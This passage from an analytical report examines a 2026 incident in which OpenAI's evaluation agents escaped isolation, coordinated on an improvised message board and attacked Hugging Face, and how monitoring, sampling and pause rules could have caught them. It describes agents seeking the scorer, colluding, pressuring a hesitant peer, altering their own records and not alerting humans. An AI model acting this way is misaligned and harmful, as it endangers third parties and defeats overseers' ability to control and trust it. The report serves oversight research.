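Overseers can reduce the disruption by stopping only part of the system. In the 52 cases, freezing single accounts or functions contained losses about as well as shutting down whole systems, and slightly faster (a median of 90 minutes compared with 114). When the Flow blockchain had to recover from counterfeit tokens in December 2025, its validators first halted everything, but the repair restricted only 1,060 accounts, fewer than one in 10,000. For a collective of agents, the equivalent is to revoke one credential or block one type of action before considering a general halt.

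They can also limit the ongoing drawbacks of emergency powers by making the powers expire unless the people subject to them renew them. After a group of seven key-holders at the blockchain service StakeWise recovered $20.7 million, the team called a vote on giving up the power it had used. Balancer's experience is a reason not to set a fixed expiry date, and Elem and Talmon recommend waiting to end the powers until security tests show that the danger has passed.

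A similar idea could ease the choice between requiring one objection and requiring three. Any one of the ten holders could delay an action for an hour, and the delay would lapse unless two others confirmed the objection. At the error rates assumed earlier, the holders would at least delay 99.99% of bad actions. They would also delay 18% of good actions for up to an hour and block fewer than 0.1% of them. With 1,000 serious actions a day, there would be about 180 mistaken delays, few enough for the overseers to review each one. A captured holder could still delay everything, so each holder would need a daily limit on objections.

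This works only if somebody appoints the holders and makes the gateways enforce their vetoes. A company can do both for its own agents, and a federation can agree on a list of holders. In an open environment, each gateway's operator would have to choose which holders to recognise, and an agent blocked at one gateway could try another.

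## Alerts and human decisions in the 2026 Hugging Face incident

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, OpenAI already had the power to stop all of them. It ran their machines, network and models, as well as the store they used as a message board, so it could watch them or shut them down without anyone else's consent. Someone still had to decide to use that power. OpenAI's staff had several warnings before the attack, so the incident is better evidence about what people do with alerts than about whether they can get them.

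The agents were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. From 8 to 13 July 2026, about 1,200 agents that had got round their isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised inside Artifactory, the company's internal store of software packages. Wijk and colleagues used a model to analyse the reasoning of 100 of the roughly 700 attackers, and nearly all of those 100 wanted to learn how the evaluation would score their work.

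### From the first observation to the shutdown

The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August gives the dates of the signals and what the staff did about each.

| Date | Signal | Kind | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents with internet access they should not have had | Probably human reading | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board |
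| 27 June | A security tool detected a scan of the internal network | Telemetry, then human reading | On-call staff traced the scan to agents that were using a message board, and let the evaluation continue |
| 4–5 July | The store broke down under the volume of agent activity, and monitoring raised an alert | Telemetry, then human reading | Staff took the store offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it |
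| 7 July | None | None | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an attack on its systems | Report from outside | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual requests involving access rights | Telemetry | Staff began stopping the runs five and a half hours later |

The agents first obtained data from inside Hugging Face's systems at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. That was about six weeks after the team's observation, two weeks after the network scan, and eight days before the alert that led to the shutdown.

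The team had noticed in late May that agents were exchanging messages and that some could reach the internet, the two facts that mattered most in July. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter public summary, admits that the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know about the board or how much the agents' communication mattered.

On 27 June the responders investigated the alert and found the right explanation, but wrongly advised that nobody needed to stop the evaluation. OpenAI does not give their reasons. One plausible reason is that ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so the responders may have taken an alert about hacking as a sign that the evaluation was working. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists both this alert and the observation in May among the warnings that the company missed or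 failed to act on.

People could notice the outage of 4 July without reading any messages. The responders found that agents had gained administrator rights over the store, and they treated this as a security fault to repair. Rebuilding the store also erased the board but did not change the agents. The first runs in Wijk and colleagues' data started at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and OpenAI dates the first message on a new board to 16:01 the next day, about 19 hours later. OpenAI notes that the main model involved had trained during the weeks when the earlier board existed.

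During the attack, OpenAI's monitoring raised no alert that led to action. Hugging Face could see only its own side of the attack, yet it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, six days before OpenAI's staff knew anything was wrong. Hugging Face's public disclosure described "tens of thousands of automated actions", according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026).

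The alert of 19 July came from a separate series of actions against OpenAI's infrastructure. The following day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had left on an outside service. When they contacted Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the address of OpenAI's store in its own investigation. Each company had held part of the evidence, and they connected the two cases within a day of comparing it. This is the monitoring gap between organisations that Reid and colleagues describe, although here sharing a small amount of information was enough to close it.

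The delay on 19 July also gave agents time to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, agents read the secrets at 14:43, and staff began stopping runs at 17:37. A complete shutdown took much longer. On 23 July, staff reported that they had stopped all work involving that family of research models, but on 29 July they found and stopped another version.

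### What counting and sampling could have shown

Counting the entries in the store would probably have shown that something was wrong. When OpenAI copied the contents on 20 July, the area containing the main board had about 20 million entries, of which about 1.2 million were messages or pieces of files. Wijk and colleagues' initial inspection suggested that ordinary use accounted for fewer than 5% of the rest, so the total was more than 20 times what ordinary use would have produced. But the count alone would not have revealed what the agents were doing, and the rebuilt store was too new to have a reliable baseline.

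Reading the board would have revealed much more. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of the messages and files on it concerned the attack. An overseer who opened five at random would have had a 99% chance of finding at least one about the attack. They might still not have understood it, because the agents wrote in dense abbreviations that the investigators found hard to interpret without context.

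Overseers who didn't know about the board could have sampled the agents' runs instead. OpenAI launched "tens of thousands" of them, which could mean anywhere from 20,000 to 90,000. If 1,200 runs showed the board plainly, a random sample of 100 runs would have had a 74% chance of including at least one of them if there were 90,000 runs in total, and a 99.8% chance if there were 20,000.

Those figures cover the whole period, and by the end of it, it was too late to prevent the attack. Six hours after the first message on the main board, only 76 agents had posted there. If all the runs had already started, a sample of 100 would have had only an 8% to 32% chance of including one of those 76.

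OpenAI could have improved these odds by sampling only runs on the 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks that it already knew no model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% came from those 198. Agents with impossible tasks had more reason to look for another way to pass. Suppose that runs were spread evenly over the tasks and that 93% of the agents on the board had an unsolved one. A sample of 100 runs on unsolved tasks would then have had a 30% to 80% chance of revealing the board after six hours, and at least a 99.7% chance over the whole period.

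People could not practically have read 100 whole runs. Many transcripts contained millions of tokens, and one million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or about 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Reading 100 runs of that length would take 5,000 hours. Overseers would have needed a model to do most of the reading, or would have had to search for revealing passages. Agents that found the board often wrote excitedly in their reasoning that they had discovered other agents, but a search would have found these passages only with suitable terms. On the wiki, a search for ordinary words missed nearly all the messages between agents.

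### Coordinators in a group without a leader

OpenAI appointed no agent to lead the others, but some began to lead anyway. The agent that started the main board was only seeking help with its own task. About ten hours later, a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget introduced itself, received the first agent's notes, and began to organise work on several projects.

Wijk and colleagues estimate that this coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, more than 100 times what it would have sent if all 1,200 agents had sent equal numbers. Its share was about 20% on 9 July and fell to 5% by 11 July as others took over.

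Its influence also spread through agents that passed work on. Of 30 randomly sampled runs, nine (30%) had at some point received an assignment traceable to it. The 95% confidence interval is about 15% to 49%, or roughly 180 to 590 agents if the sample represents all 1,200. This interval accounts for sampling error but not for mistakes in tracing the assignments, a task the investigators largely left to AI agents.

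Some agents treated a coordinator's requests as orders. During the attack, one agent asked the rest of the "swarm" to hold while it prepared the next step, and OpenAI quotes the reasoning of an agent that decided to wait for permission. Another agent hesitated because it recognised that the attack was unauthorised, but a peer set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. Agents did not always obey, however, and one complained that others had ignored its requests to pause.

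The group could also change direction without a single leader. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. The main organisers were agents other than the coordinator of the earlier projects, and one of them had made an important breakthrough that afternoon.

This makes the collective less leaderless than the example one, and in some ways easier to oversee. A program that counted assignments by sender would have identified the coordinator within a day, and a person could then have read its messages to learn what many other agents were working on. But a monitor placed on that agent on 9 July would have been watching the wrong agent by 11 July, so overseers would have had to repeat the count every few hours.

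It is harder to tell whether stopping the coordinators would have stopped the group. A model identified 11 agents as the main coordinators of the attack, and all their runs had ended by early 12 July. Activity then dropped sharply, but a large share of the other agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons the investigators could not determine, so the drop may have had little to do with losing the coordinators. By 13 July, another agent had become an important coordinator of the remaining work.

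In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did. Some thought reporting was not part of their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. One agent found a private key in a log and called for urgent containment, but it posted the call on the board. Giving agents a direct channel to an overseer would remove one of these obstacles, though nobody has shown that agents in this situation would use it.

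### What the investigators could check

Most of these figures come from three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices and used about $400,000 worth of AI models. That is roughly $300 per transcript, which covered at least 12 separate searches of the whole set and other analysis.

The researchers could read only a small part of the material, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents produced over a thousand pages of reports and made serious mistakes. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a graph, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three researchers, semi-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". About 5% of the agents involved in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol. Ajeya Cotra, another of the researchers, told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting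 harder*) that the team did not believe the model had deceived them but could not confirm this.

The choice of transcripts mattered as much as the quality of the analysis. For the first two visits, OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the researchers and OpenAI traced random messages to their authors, they found that this set covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, a search for the board's address produced about 1,200 transcripts. The researchers then traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that had posted them, and six more to a likely author. Overseers can check their own logs for gaps in the same way, by testing whether they can trace a random sample of messages to their authors.

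Some agents altered parts of their own records, so overseers need at least one log from a source that agents cannot write to.

The investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July. It excluded the earlier training runs, the events of 19 July and the quality of OpenAI's response. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the researchers state that they noted every removal important to their conclusions. They did not check OpenAI's own report. Their work is therefore independent evidence about the agents, but only OpenAI has given a detailed account of what the staff knew and decided.

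### Pausing by default

OpenAI responded with new rules for handling alerts. It is also extending its monitoring of models' chains of thought, the reasoning text they produce as they work, to training runs and evaluations of its most advanced models. The system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding concerning activity. The most severe alerts page people at any hour. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

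On 27 June the evaluation continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. Under the new rule, it would have had to stop unless somebody could show that the alert was wrong. The responders could not have shown that, because they had confirmed that agents were scanning the network and using a message board.

The rule would also have helped on 19 July if the 12:03 alert had counted as severe and staff had paused the runs by 12:33. They would have acted five hours sooner, and more than two hours before agents read the 956 secrets. The attack on Hugging Face was also slow enough for such a rule to help. The agents ran their first command on one of its servers eleven and a half hours after they first accessed internal data. They then took up to 13 hours to gain administrator-level access to several groups of machines.

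In an evaluation that tells agents to hack, a tired responder could decide that hacking is expected and dismiss the alert as a false alarm. OpenAI plans to reduce responders' discretion by listing behaviours that require escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents or runs. That category would have covered both the observation in May and the alert in June. The company also plans to specify which teams respond, who may pause or isolate a system, and who approves a restart.

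Frequent false alarms would make OpenAI's pause requirement harder to follow. If a monitor wrongly paged staff about one run in 1,000, an evaluation with 20,000 to 90,000 runs would produce 20 to 90 false pages. At 30 minutes each, these would take 10 to 45 hours to investigate. This might be tolerable if each unresolved page paused only the run concerned, but if it paused the whole evaluation, staff would soon be under pressure to dismiss alerts quickly. OpenAI requires a pause of the "relevant activity" but doesn't specify how much that includes.

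Two more tools are still in development. One would work like a lease, ending an evaluation automatically if paged staff did not respond within a short time. The other would find and halt runs across the company by type of agent, task or workload. It might have prevented the ten-day gap between the alert on 19 July and the shutdown of the last version of the research model.

The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* describes a later monitoring system that checks the model's internal activations at every token and is also meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. It adds about 20% to the computing cost, and OpenAI now requires it for its most capable training runs.

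### Would an earlier page have changed the outcome?

OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it has not published a test of this. The claim is plausible because the agents discussed the board and the attack openly in their reasoning, and Wijk and colleagues found no sign that they disguised their thoughts to mislead the evaluation's scorer. But OpenAI improved its methods for recognising this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so detecting this incident would be weak evidence that the monitoring would detect the next one. OpenAI also gives no false-positive rate, so it is unclear whether the page would have stood out from others.

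Even a perfectly timed alert might have achieved little under the old rules. With an alert a day before the breach, staff would have learned by early on 10 July at the latest that agents in an ExploitGym evaluation were using the package store as a message board. Staff had already learned this on 27 June and let the run continue. The pause rule is therefore at least as important as the better monitor, but the company's claim covers only the monitor.

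Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that a model's chain of thought does not always accurately describe its goals, as research at Anthropic and elsewhere has shown. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI replied that the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions. A monitor that also examined actions, such as messages to other agents or attempts to reach the internet, would depend less on that training working. OpenAI's monitors examine both actions and reasoning.

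Outside critics have asked for more than faster alerts. Daniel Alabi of the University of Illinois argues that OpenAI relied on a judgement made at the start of the test, even though the risk of a long task can grow as agents acquire new abilities. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that he wants each such change to prompt a new decision about whether the task should continue. The agents gained internet access in May, administrator rights over the store on 26 June, internet access again on 8 July, and working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July. Alabi's rule would have led to four decisions before the breach if somebody had noticed the changes in time. OpenAI's responders found the evidence of administrator rights only on 5 July, nine days after the agents had gained them.

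Cotra objects to relying on containment alone, which she calls a "losing battle". She argues that agents will be much more capable in six months and, if they are still inclined to cheat, will look for new ways around OpenAI's containment. She wants common standards that leave models with no incentive to cheat on tests. OpenAI is also changing its training to discourage cheating, so the disagreement is partly about whether a company can be trusted to fix this alone. The rebuilt message board supports Cotra's point, because repairing the store did not change the agents' reasons for using it.

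Restarting a paused model may be the hardest decision to govern. In an earlier case, OpenAI withdrew a different model from internal use after it got around its restrictions, then restored access some weeks later under new monitoring. The company had replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct and missed only minor cases. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* objects that the company made this decision without a properly formalised standard. The replay is still a better test than any OpenAI has reported for its claim about the Hugging Face incident, but it checks only failures the company already knew about and does not measure false alarms.

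The restart on 7 July had an even weaker basis, because the leaders responsible for the response did not know what the agents had been using the store for. OpenAI is still reviewing how that happened. State officials may examine it too. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in August, and according to Axios, other states' attorneys general have asked it to preserve internal documents.
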